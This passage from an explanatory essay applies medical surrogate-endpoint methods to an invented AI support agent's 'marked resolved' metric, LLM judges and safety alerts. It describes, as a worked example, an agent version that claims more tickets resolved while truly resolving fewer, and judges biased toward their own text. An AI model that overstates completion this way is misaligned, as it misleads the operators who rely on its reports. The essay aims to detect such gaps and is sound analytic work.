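If *m* and *u* are the same for both versions, the version can change the outcome only by changing the share of tickets marked. If marked tickets are resolved more often than unmarked ones, the version that marks more tickets must resolve more. Buyse and Molenberghs prove that the four criteria together are necessary and sufficient for a yes-or-no surrogate like this one to be valid.

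### Version B raises the metric and lowers the outcome

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets marked resolved | 8,800 | 9,200 |
| Marked tickets truly resolved | 6,600 (75%) | 6,440 (70%) |
| Tickets not marked | 1,200 | 800 |
| Unmarked tickets truly resolved | 300 (25%) | 160 (20%) |
| All tickets truly resolved | 6,900 (69%) | 6,600 (66%) |

Some unmarked tickets count as truly resolved because the agent left them open while waiting for a reply, and the customer never needed to write again. The 75 percent for version A is a little below the 78 percent staff found when they audited 200 completion claims, but the difference is well within that audit's margin of error.

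The change of version lowers the outcome by 3 points and raises the metric by 4. With 10,000 tickets per version, neither difference is plausibly due to chance. The mark also predicts the outcome. The odds of true resolution are 9 times as high for marked tickets as for unmarked ones under version A, and 9.3 times as high under version B. A manager who checked only whether the mark still predicted the outcome as well as before would feel reassured.

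The capture criterion fails, though. A marked ticket has a 75 percent chance of being truly resolved if version A handled it and a 70 percent chance if version B did. Unmarked tickets show the same 5-point gap. If version B had matched version A's resolution rates in both groups, its extra marks would have raised true resolution by 2 points, to 0.92 × 75 + 0.08 × 25 = 71 percent. Because its rates were 5 points lower in both groups, true resolution instead fell by 3 points overall.

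Statisticians call this the **surrogate paradox**: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. The arrhythmia drugs in CAST are the usual medical example. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

- Patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
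- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least nowhere downwards.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do no worse than untreated ones.

Version B meets the first two conditions but violates the last. These conditions are weaker than the capture criterion because they allow the treatment to help in ways that the surrogate misses. They suit the shop, which can accept a metric that understates a good update, provided it knows this may happen, but not one that hides a bad update.

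The condition about the whole distribution matters for any metric with more than two values. Suppose an LLM judge scores tickets 0, 1 or 2. Under both versions, 20 percent of tickets scored 0 are truly resolved, as are 75 percent of those scored 1 and 80 percent of those scored 2. The old version scores 1 on every ticket, while the new one scores 0 on 45 percent of tickets and 2 on the rest. The average score rises from 1.0 to 1.1 while true resolution falls from 75 to 53 percent, even though the score captures the new version's whole effect on resolution. Operators who use a graded score should therefore look at how many tickets fall into each grade as well as the average.

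### Passing the test proves little

Version B fails by a wide margin, so the shop can reject the mark as a basis for choosing between these two versions. Showing that a metric passes is much harder. The capture criterion requires a difference to be zero, and a test that finds no significant difference may just have had too few patients to detect one.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon alfa in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two by six months. The drug did harm. By six months, 37 percent of patients on placebo and 54 percent on interferon had lost two lines, and by a year 38 and 54 percent had lost three. Patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing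 three by a year.

Losing two lines by six months looks like an excellent surrogate for losing three later, and it passes all four tests. After adjustment for the six-month result, the drug's effect was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34). But among patients who had *not* lost two lines by six months, 9 of 65 on placebo (14 percent) and 9 of 40 on interferon (22.5 percent) went on to lose three. The trial was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance or to damage from the drug that the six-month reading missed.

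The shop would have had the same trouble with a smaller test. With 300 tickets per version, the 5-point gap among marked tickets would have had a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and version B's metric would have passed.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, tried to get around this by estimating how much of the effect a surrogate captures, instead of testing whether it captures everything:

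proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect)

The total effect is the ordinary difference between the groups. The adjusted effect is the difference that remains among patients with the same surrogate value. If no difference remains, the proportion is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the confidence interval is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

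For version B, the total effect is −3 points and the adjusted effect is −5:

1 − (−5 ÷ −3) ≈ −0.67

So the marks "explain" minus 67 percent of the fall in true resolutions, which makes no sense as a share. The proportion can also exceed 100 percent. If an update adds the same 400 marks, worth 2 points, but loses 1 point among tickets with the same mark, its total effect is +1 and its adjusted effect is −1, so the proportion explained is 200 percent. If it loses 2 points instead, the total effect is zero and the proportion is undefined, as *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes for the current form of the measure. In all these cases the update gains through the metric but loses in other ways, and these are the updates an operator most needs to find.

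The share of a treatment's effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, adjusting for the surrogate halves the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the surrogate explains 50 percent of the effect. When the same effect is measured as the excess odds (the odds ratio minus one), the surrogate explains 73 percent. Often nothing in the data favors one scale over the other.

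In practice, the wide confidence intervals are a bigger problem. Freedman and colleagues applied their method to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. In the placebo group, 8.8 percent had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9 percent in the drug group. Cholesterol after one year explained 50 percent of the difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 591 percent. In the macular degeneration trial, the early loss of sight explained 45 percent, with an interval from −30 to 435 percent.

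The intervals are so wide because the formula divides by the total effect, which in both trials was only a little more than two standard errors from zero. Freedman and colleagues calculate that it should be at least four standard errors from zero. Even at four, a surrogate that explains the whole effect would have only about a 25 percent chance of being shown to explain more than three quarters of it.

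Few drug trials measure an effect four standard errors from zero, but a busy agent can produce enough data to do so quickly. The shop's 3-point fall is about 4.5 standard errors from zero after only two weeks. The shop can also avoid the division and report the adjusted effect, which is that version B did 5 points worse among marked tickets, give or take 1.3. That number is easy to read and doesn't become extremely large when the total effect is small.

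For a future metric, the shop could decide beforehand to pass it if the adjusted effect is within 1 point of zero. A margin of error of 1 point would take about 14,400 marked tickets per version, or a little over three weeks of tickets in all, and the shop would need an even larger test unless the estimate was almost exactly zero. By then it would also know the true effect of the change fairly well. Buyse and Molenberghs point out the same problem in medicine, where nobody needs the surrogate for a trial that precisely measures the effect on the true endpoint. The test is worth running only for what it suggests about similar changes later.

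### Causes that nobody measured

Another objection would remain even with more data. Random assignment makes the two versions' tickets comparable overall, but not their *marked* tickets, because each version determines which of its tickets are marked.

Suppose a version C treats every customer as version A does but also marks 400 of the tickets that version A leaves open. A quarter of those 400 are truly resolved, so 6,700 of version C's 9,200 marked tickets, or 72.8 percent, are truly resolved. That rate is 2 points lower than version A's, although no customer was served worse. Part of version B's 5-point gap may have the same cause. A change in the mix of marked tickets can also hide a real decline, if a version does worse work but marks only the easiest tickets.

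Ticket difficulty is a common cause here, since easy tickets are more likely both to be marked and to be solved. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this objection and cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the point that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. The mark is predictive only because of the circumstances in which the agent sets it, so it would stop predicting anything if the shop flipped a coin to decide which tickets to mark.

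One reply is to record the common causes and compare tickets that match on them, for instance marked refund tickets under version A with those under version B. This helps with the type of ticket, and perhaps with its length or the customer's history, but not with unrecorded causes such as the customer's patience.

Others reply that a surrogate doesn't have to cause the outcome. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, discuss signs in the retina that may mirror brain damage in cerebral malaria. These signs could be informative even though the retina isn't thought to pass the disease on to the brain. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe two schools of thought. In one, which has been popular in vaccine research, researchers reason from the surrogate's effect on the outcome, as in Prentice's criteria. In the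 other, common in cancer research, they ask only whether a treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome (trial-level association), which usually takes data from many trials.

The second reply seems to me stronger than the first for a monitor's purposes — the shop wants to predict, and

 it can do without a causal story as long as the predictions hold up. But a single comparison gives it only one effect on the metric and one effect on the outcome, which is too little to predict from.

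Evaluating a metric within a single comparison takes some judgment. MacCormick and colleagues recommend three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? The last question is easy to overlook. Suppose the shop's metric is average reply time, and an update makes the agent answer questions about opening hours faster. Speed matters mainly to customers trying to stop a wrongly addressed parcel before it ships, and they now wait slightly longer. The average improves, but more parcels go to the wrong address. A "yes" to any of the three questions is a reason to measure the outcome, though it doesn't prove that the metric is bad.

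*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". That is fair for drug trials, which are small and slow. The criteria are more useful for an agent that handles thousands of tickets a week, mostly for rejecting bad metrics, as with version B.

### Accurate predictions that miss the effect

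People who are dissatisfied with a metric often try to replace it with a better predictor. For example, the shop could train a model to estimate from the full transcript whether each customer will return. Two studies from 2026 examine AI predictions as surrogates, and both find that accuracy alone doesn't make a prediction a good surrogate.

In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) train a model on untreated patients to predict an outcome from a measurement such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply the model to measurements taken before and after treatment and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect.

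In one simulation, the outcome depended on two hidden factors, and the treatment changed only one of them. One model had imprecise data on the factor that the treatment changed and precise data on the other. A second model had the reverse. Both explained 51 percent of the variation in outcomes, so an ordinary accuracy check could not have told them apart. The true treatment effect, calculated from the simulation's equations, was about 0.66. The first model underestimated it by 0.53, or roughly 80 percent, and the second by 0.01.

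Dean and colleagues also tested a real model, which predicted heart failure from ECGs with an average AUROC of 0.85, on breast cancer patients who took one of two drugs known to raise the risk. It recovered the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab, which probably harms the heart by a different mechanism. This result is only suggestive, because the benchmark was an estimate from patient records rather than a randomized trial, but it fits the simulation's finding that the same accurate model can be a decent surrogate for one treatment and a poor one for another.

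To fix this, they observe the true outcome for a few treated patients and correct the prediction by its average error. With outcomes for 5 percent of patients, the first model's error shrank from −0.53 to 0.03, and the confidence interval was 29 percent narrower than one based on those outcomes alone. The gain depends on how well the surrogate predicts. The shop's marks account for only about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. If it audited 500 of version B's tickets, using the marks in this way would reduce its margin of error only from 4.2 points to 4.0, so it might as well use the audit alone.

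Companies such as Spotify run A/B tests, in which they randomly show each user one of two versions of a product. Some people now propose asking a language model how users would respond instead of testing on them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who all work at Spotify, treats the model's answers as a surrogate and shows that they give the right effect under two assumptions. One is Prentice's capture criterion, applied among users with the same recorded characteristics. The other is that the relationship between the model's answers and human behavior stays the same in the new test.

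Persson and colleagues tried this on headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, using 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, predicted a fall of 0.045 points, or 39 percent of the real effect. They then used human data to convert the model's predictions into expected click rates. A simple linear conversion raised the predicted fall to 48 percent of the real effect, and two methods that were more flexible raised it to 62 and 68 percent.

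They are too generous in reporting that the flexible methods close the gap. The estimates were still about a third too small. That difference was within sampling error, but a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real, as in the macular degeneration trial.

Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the model's answers, which also affects LLM judges. In the simplest case, an effect estimated from noisy answers shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

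signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ number of answers averaged)

If the noise is as large as the signal, one answer per ticket gives half the true effect, while the average of ten gives 91 percent. Running the judge more times costs little, so teams that use an LLM judge to compare versions should average its answers. Averaging won't remove a mistake the judge makes every time, such as giving a ticket a better score because the closing message sounds confident.

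Persson and colleagues also offer a test that would have revealed the problem with version B. The shop pools both versions' tickets and finds that 72.4 percent of marked tickets and 23 percent of unmarked ones were truly resolved. It then uses these rates to predict true resolutions for each version and checks, ideally on tickets it held back, whether the predictions are right on average. The predictions are 2.5 points too low for version A and 2.5 points too high for version B, about five standard errors in each case. A metric that fails this test is unfit for the comparison. The test covers only treatments that people have already received, so a metric that passes may still fail on the next change.

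This limits what any surrogate can do for a new kind of change. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that headlines are close to an ideal case, since the treatment is a line of text and the outcome is a click. It adds that the assumptions become harder to defend as new treatments differ more from past ones. The shop's store-credit tool would differ in this way. Spotify suggests using a model's predictions to screen out weak ideas before running a real experiment. The shop could do the same with simulated customers, then test the remaining versions on real tickets.

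## Test the metric across many version changes and set a threshold

In the invented shop, version B raised the share of tickets marked resolved by 4 points and lowered the share truly resolved by 3. The shop has measured both effects for only one change. To predict how the next change will affect true resolutions from its effect on marked ones, it needs both measurements from many changes. Medical researchers get the equivalent data from collections of randomized trials.

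### One point for each trial

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) introduced the method that much later work builds on. Researchers start with trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on each endpoint and plot the two effects as one point. A line fitted to the points then predicts the effect on the true endpoint in a new trial that measured only the surrogate.

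Suppose the shop tested five edits to its agent's prompt before version B:

| Prompt edit | Effect on tickets marked resolved (points) | Effect on tickets truly resolved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter greeting | +1 | +0.5 |
| Clearer refund instructions | +2 | +1.5 |
| More formal tone | −1 | −1 |
| Order lookup before every reply | +3 | +1.5 |
| New sign-off | 0 | 0 |

The **trial-level R²** measures how closely the points follow a line:

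trial-level R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of surrogate effects × variance of true effects)

For the five edits, this is 1.625² ÷ (2.5 × 1.125), or about 0.94. The scale runs from 0, where a straight line is no help in predicting the effect on the true endpoint from the effect on the surrogate, to 1, where the line predicts it exactly.

Buyse and colleagues also report an **individual-level R²**, the squared correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients, after removing differences between trials and treatments. The shop can calculate it from individual tickets, and it was only about 0.1 in the comparison of versions A and B.

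The line alone isn't enough for a decision, because a new change may land well below it. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes using the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit at a stated confidence. To find it, the shop draws a band around the line that should contain 95 percent of new results, then finds where the band's lower edge crosses zero. For the five edits, this is at about 1.9 points. An edit that raises marks by 1 point has a predicted benefit of half a point, but the band runs from −0.6 to +1.6, so the edit could easily do harm.

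Buyse and colleagues tried their method on four trials that compared two combinations of chemotherapy drugs in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Four data points, one per trial, were too few, so in the two larger trials they treated each hospital as a separate unit, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² about 0.89.

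They concluded that progression can stand in for survival in this disease. But most patients died within a year of progression, so the surrogate saves little time. All 50 points also came from the same comparison of two treatments, so they are weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

The method gave weaker support for early loss of sight as a surrogate in the trial of interferon alfa for macular degeneration. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, split that trial into 37 centers and found a trial-level R² of 0.38 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.61). They judged this too low for the drug's effect at six months to predict its effect at one year.

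### Hip bone density, a surrogate that passed

The fluoride trial, in which bones became denser but still broke, helped discredit bone density as a surrogate. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that a new osteoporosis drug prevented fractures. In 2013 a group of academics founded SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint, to find out whether density could work as a surrogate after all. Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told the University of California, San Francisco, that the group eventually collected data on 160,000 patients from 52 randomized trials.

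In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) calculated how much more hip bone density rose on the drug than on placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures, for each placebo-controlled trial that had the necessary measurements. The table gives their results for density measured after 24 months.

| Type of fracture | Trials | Fractures | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
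|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, seen on X-rays | 14 | 4,402 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 837 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |
| Non-vertebral | 15 | 6,440 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| All clinical | 15 | 7,353 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04% |
| All | 15 | 10,459 | 0.66 (0.25 to 0.80) | 1.83% |

Suppose a new drug raises hip density by 2.5 percentage points more than placebo. It exceeds every threshold except the one for hip fractures, so its makers could predict with some confidence that it would reduce vertebral fractures, but not hip fractures. A single R² for all fractures would hide this difference. The shop should likewise set separate thresholds for refunds and address changes.

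These figures come from 70,000 to 81,000 people, but the intervals are wide because each trial counts as only one data point. The thresholds are uncertain too. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 2.46 for the vertebral threshold of 1.43, so a drug that barely exceeds that threshold is a doubtful case.

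Researchers often cite an R² of 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate, but it is only a convention. IFP, a US think tank that has written a history of SABRE, points out that diastolic blood pressure has an R² of only 0.58, even though it is a well-established surrogate for stroke.

A threshold also applies to only one measurement window. When density is measured after 12 months, the vertebral threshold falls to 0.84 percent because density has had less time to rise. The earlier measurement is also a weaker guide, with the R² falling to 0.59. If the shop starts measuring its metric after one day instead of one week, it has to recalculate the threshold.

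On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified the surrogate, which is the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, measured with a type of X-ray scan called DXA. The qualification covers only phase 3 trials (the large trials that usually precede approval) of experimental treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The announcement gives no threshold, although the project's early proposal, in FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update*, suggested a minimum gain, such as 3 percent.

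According to Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, the FDA's decision doesn't establish that one patient's gain in density predicts whether she will break a bone. Density also can't replace safety measurements, and a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence.

### Why validation took twelve years

Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial recorded it, so the evidence already existed when SABRE began. But it was scattered across about 15 companies. Some data sets had changed owners through mergers, and the researchers had to track them down and negotiate legal terms for each transfer. According to IFP, they did this alongside their teaching and clinical work, on roughly $2 million over more than a decade. A single fracture trial often costs more than $500 million, but no company had much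 reason to pay for a surrogate that its competitors could use for free.

The researchers had assembled and analyzed the data by 2018 and sent the FDA their first formal letter that year. The agency accepted their full plan in 2022. In March 2024 it announced it would decide by January 2025, but it missed that date by eleven months. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to get through this program.

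The shop owns its data and needs nobody's permission to use it, so it can avoid most of this delay. Neglect can still make the data unusable, for example if one team keeps the metric's results, another keeps the customer outcomes, and nobody records which version each belongs to.

### Good for tickets, useless for changes

Schultzberg applied the medical method to products built on language models in October 2026. Each change to the product corresponds to a trial. The surrogate is the score on an *eval*, a set of test tasks that a team runs before release, often graded by an LLM. The true endpoint is whatever an A/B test measures among real users. His numbers for a support agent come from algebra and simulation, and his only real data are headline tests.

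Schultzberg first proves that validity at one level doesn't imply validity at the other. Suppose the shop's metric is reply length, and nothing else about the agent affects customers. Some changes lengthen replies to technical questions, where more detail helps, while others lengthen replies about deliveries, where it annoys people. Within each experiment, the metric captures the whole effect of the change, as Prentice requires. But if you know only that the next change lengthens replies, you can't tell whether it will help. In the proof, too, the surrogate carries the whole effect in every experiment, but the direction of its link with the outcome varies at random between experiments.

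A score can also predict the effect of every change perfectly and still fail Prentice's capture criterion. Suppose each change raises the average outcome by exactly as much as it raises the average score, but the score on any single ticket is a very noisy measure of how well the agent served the customer. The score then fails the criterion because two customers with the same score can have different expected outcomes depending on which version served them.

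Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate needs both kinds of validity. Buyse and colleagues required a high R² at each level. Alonso and colleagues, who include several of the same people, later wrote that someone who only wants to predict a treatment's effect in a new trial could use the trial level alone. The later position suits evals better, since a test task has no customer who might come back within seven days, so the team usually can't calculate an individual-level R².

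### Noise can hide a useful metric

A team never sees the true effect of a change. It sees an estimate, and the errors in the estimates make the points scatter. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the estimates have an error variance of 1. The true effects on resolution have a variance of 0.09, and the A/B tests add an error variance of another 0.09. If the true trial-level R² is 0.6, the team will observe

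0.6 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might well throw away a useful eval. The same problem may partly explain the low R² for hip fractures, which are so rare that estimates of each drug's effect on them are noisy.

The remedy is to subtract the average error variance from each observed variance before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The correction raised the average estimate from 0.13 to 0.53, though a typical estimate from one log was still off by about 0.17.

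The correction assumes that errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the shop reads the marks and the outcomes from the same tickets. If version B happens to draw a few hundred easy tickets, both numbers rise. On single tickets, the mark and the outcome have a correlation of about 0.3, so the errors do too. In Schultzberg's simulation, errors with that correlation produced an estimated R² of 0.86 when the true value was 0.6. The shop could read the marks from a random half of the tickets and the outcomes from the other half, though this would make both estimates less precise. Or it could use the fuller version of Buyse and colleagues' model, which also estimates the correlation between errors.

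A filtered log is harder to repair. Many teams run an A/B test only if a change has done well on the eval. The tested changes then have similar scores, and the correction may subtract more noise than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. His statistical repair works only if the team knows what its old filter was.

### When to release, reject or run an experiment

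Once the shop has the corrected numbers, it can turn them into a rule. In Schultzberg's example, past changes raised the eval score by 0.5 points on average and true resolution by 0.05. For a new change, the prediction is:

predicted effect on true resolution = 0.05 + 0.093 × (eval gain − 0.5)

The actual effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. The team decides that it will release a change without an experiment only if the chance that the change fails to help is at most 10 percent. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the predicted effect must then be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.28 points. Solving for the eval gain gives the rule:

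- If the eval gain is at least 2.94 points, release the change.
- If the eval score falls by 3.02 points or more, reject it.
- For anything in between, run an A/B test.

The release threshold is a surrogate threshold effect, calculated for a risk that the team chooses. An eval gain of 2 points is below this threshold. The predicted effect is +0.19 points, but there is about a 19 percent chance that the change does no good.

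Under this rule, the team would use the eval alone to release 14 percent of its changes and reject 6 percent. It would still need experiments for the other 80 percent, even though an R² of 0.6 is respectable by medical standards. About 5 percent of the released changes would fail to help, fewer than the 10 percent allowed, because most of them score well above the threshold.

A more precise eval makes the rule more useful. Halving the eval's standard error lowers the release threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling the original error raises it to 5.18. Adding test tasks is usually cheaper than running longer experiments on customers, so it is a good use of money.

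All of these figures assume that the team knows the true averages and variances, but a real team has to estimate them. Schultzberg simulated this too, with a stricter limit of 5 percent on releases that fail to help. With 100 past changes in the log, one log in five produced a rule that broke the limit. With 400, about one in 17 did. The average error rate stayed below the limit in both cases, but a team has only one log and can't tell whether the rule it produced breaks the limit.

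### A judge that is slightly harsher on the new version

Suppose an LLM judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 5 percent of bad ones. If these rates are the same for both versions, the judge shrinks every difference between versions by 15 percent. The rule still works because the past effects shrank by the same proportion.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's good replies, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The old version gives good replies to 63 percent of tasks and the new one to 65 percent, a real gain of 2 points. The judge's pass rates are:

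old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30 percent

The 2.0-point gain has become a 0.25-point loss. Adding more tasks would only make the team more certain of the wrong answer.

The rates in this example are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Some LLM judges favor text they wrote themselves, so a shop that switches its agent to a different model could create such a gap without changing the judge. Staff can look for a gap by labeling a random sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. To measure the difference in the judge's pass rates to within 3 points, they would need to label enough replies to find about 770 good ones from each version. If the shop knows only that the judge's error rates differ between versions by at most 3 points, the true effect in this example could be anywhere from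 −3.8 to +3.2.

### What happened with real headlines

Schultzberg's real data come from Upworthy, the website whose headline tests Persson and colleagues also used. He removed experiments with faulty randomization or too few readers, which left 183 of the original 4,873. Each compared two headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

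The ratings predicted almost nothing, with a corrected trial-level R² of 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low figure because both effects were measured fairly precisely. The release threshold was 134 points, which no headline could reach because the scale ends at 100, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

When a metric carries no information, the threshold moves out of reach and the team goes back to experiments, which is how a safety rule should fail. But the test was easy, because people often click on a headline because it withholds information, and the judge was rating headlines on whether they did that. The test doesn't show that better-chosen evals would fail, or that the rule would work with an eval that succeeds. Schultzberg gives no example of a team that used the rule to release changes to a real product and then confirmed that the changes had helped.

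### Pooling unlike changes can manufacture a correlation

A shop that wants more points may be tempted to put every change it has ever made on one plot. Suppose half of its changes were switches to cheaper models, which lowered both the eval score and true resolution by 3 points on average. The other half were upgrades to better models, which raised both by 3. Within each group, the effects on the two measures vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The trial-level R² is therefore zero in both groups, but when the shop pools them it gets:

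9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81

The eval has only revealed which changes were upgrades, and the shop knew that already. It can't help anyone choose between two upgrades.

Schultzberg also simulated a milder and more realistic case. The R² was 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps and 0.27 for the two pooled, so the pooled figure described neither type of change. When he applied the pooled rule to model swaps, 10.6 percent of the released swaps failed to help, above the limit of 5 percent. A rule fitted to the swaps alone would have required an eval gain of 13.5 points, so in practice every swap would have gone to an experiment.

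Teams should define their groups before they look at the results. They can then fit a separate line to each group and check whether the slopes agree, or predict the outcomes of changes they held back. Neither check finds a group that nobody thought of. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to an unidentified group with a weaker relationship. The estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26 percent of the released changes failed to help, compared with the 10 percent the rule allowed.

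The bone density researchers had the same worry, because most of their trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, while newer drugs build it. Vilaca and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the older type. For all clinical fractures, the 24-month R² fell from 0.71 to 0.65 and the threshold hardly changed, from 2.04 to 2.07 percent. This is limited reassurance, because they had removed only two of the 15 trials. The 12-month data included five trials of other drugs. Three of these drugs imitate a hormone that stimulates bone growth, and all three reduced vertebral fractures by more than the line predicted. Underestimating the benefit doesn't harm patients, but it suggests that one line may not fit every kind of drug.

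### With five past changes instead of two hundred

The shop's five prompt edits gave an R² of 0.94 and a threshold of 1.9 points. Version B raised marks by 4 points, more than twice the threshold. The line predicted a rise in true resolution of about 2.5 points, with a 95 percent band from 1.1 to 3.8, but true resolution fell by 3 points. When the shop adds version B as a sixth point, the R² drops from 0.94 to 0.02.

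Five points are too few to set a threshold. Even if all five came from one well-defined group, an observed correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. Buyse and colleagues found that fitting their full model to ten simulated trials failed in 18 to 56 percent of runs, depending on how much the trials differed, but almost never failed with 50 trials.

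The shop's experiments are also too noisy. With 10,000 tickets per version, the estimated effect on true resolution has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so much of the spread among the five edits could be chance. To reach the standard error of 0.3 points in Schultzberg's example, each experiment would need about 95,000 tickets, which would take the shop more than nine weeks to collect. Even at two weeks each, 200 experiments would take nearly eight years. A rule like Schultzberg's is realistic for a company with millions of users, or perhaps for a vendor that runs the same agent for hundreds of shops and can pool similar changes.

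The shop could get more points by splitting each experiment by country or ticket type, as Buyse and colleagues split their trials by hospital. This would show whether the metric tracks outcomes across different customers, but not across different changes, because every point from one experiment shares the same change.

For now, the shop should measure true resolution for every important change and use the metric for lower-stakes decisions. It can rank ideas by their effect on the metric and test the most promising ones first. It can also reject versions that score very badly. A wrong rejection loses an improvement but doesn't make service worse for any customer. The shop can estimate how often this happens by running experiments on a few randomly chosen rejects.

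Meanwhile, the shop should build the kind of log that SABRE had to spend years reconstructing. Each entry should record the kind of change (written down before the results arrive), both effects with their standard errors, and why the shop chose to test that change. The log should include failed changes as well as successful ones, and version B is the most informative entry so far.

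## Judge safety separately from quiet dashboards

Suppose the invented shop ran experiments for years and showed that its metric predicts true resolutions for every kind of version change. It still wouldn't know whether the agent sends customers' addresses to strangers. A metric validated for one outcome needs separate evidence for any other. In the ILLUMINATE trial, for example, torcetrapib improved cholesterol, but more patients died taking it than in the control group. The shop has listed its harms as separate endpoints, but most are rare and some appear only in transcripts. In practice, operators tend to judge safety by whether any alerts have fired.

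"No alerts" is a surrogate for "no harm". Say the shop has an alert for account changes made before an identity check, and nobody receives an alert for a week. The dashboard looks the same in three different cases. The agent may have made no such changes. It may have made some that the detector missed, for instance because the detector counted asking for a name as an identity check. Or nobody may have been looking, because the program that reads the access log stopped on Tuesday or the alerts go to an engineer who has left.

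California had a problem of this last kind with self-driving cars that stalled in traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of these incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). San Francisco officials thought public reports covered only a fraction of the stalls, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

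When no incident is recorded, the agent may never have faced the risk. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to summarize issues in a code repository while leaving out sensitive data. The agent read only the issue titles, so it never saw the data. An LLM judge scored this as safe handling, but a human reviewer said the test didn't apply.

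### What zero alerts can rule out

Suppose each task has the same chance *p* of a violation, tasks are independent, and the detector catches a share *s* of violations. The chance of seeing no alerts in *n* tasks is then:

(1 − *s* × *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the violation rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, the operator would have seen at least one alert more than 95 percent of the time. For large *n*, the bound is close to:

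upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (*s* × *n*)

With a perfect detector, 3,000 tasks without an alert give a bound of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the detector catches only 40 percent of violations, the bound is 3 ÷ (0.4 × 3,000), or 0.25 percent. For an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a month, a clean record over 3,000 tasks is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 250 violations a month.

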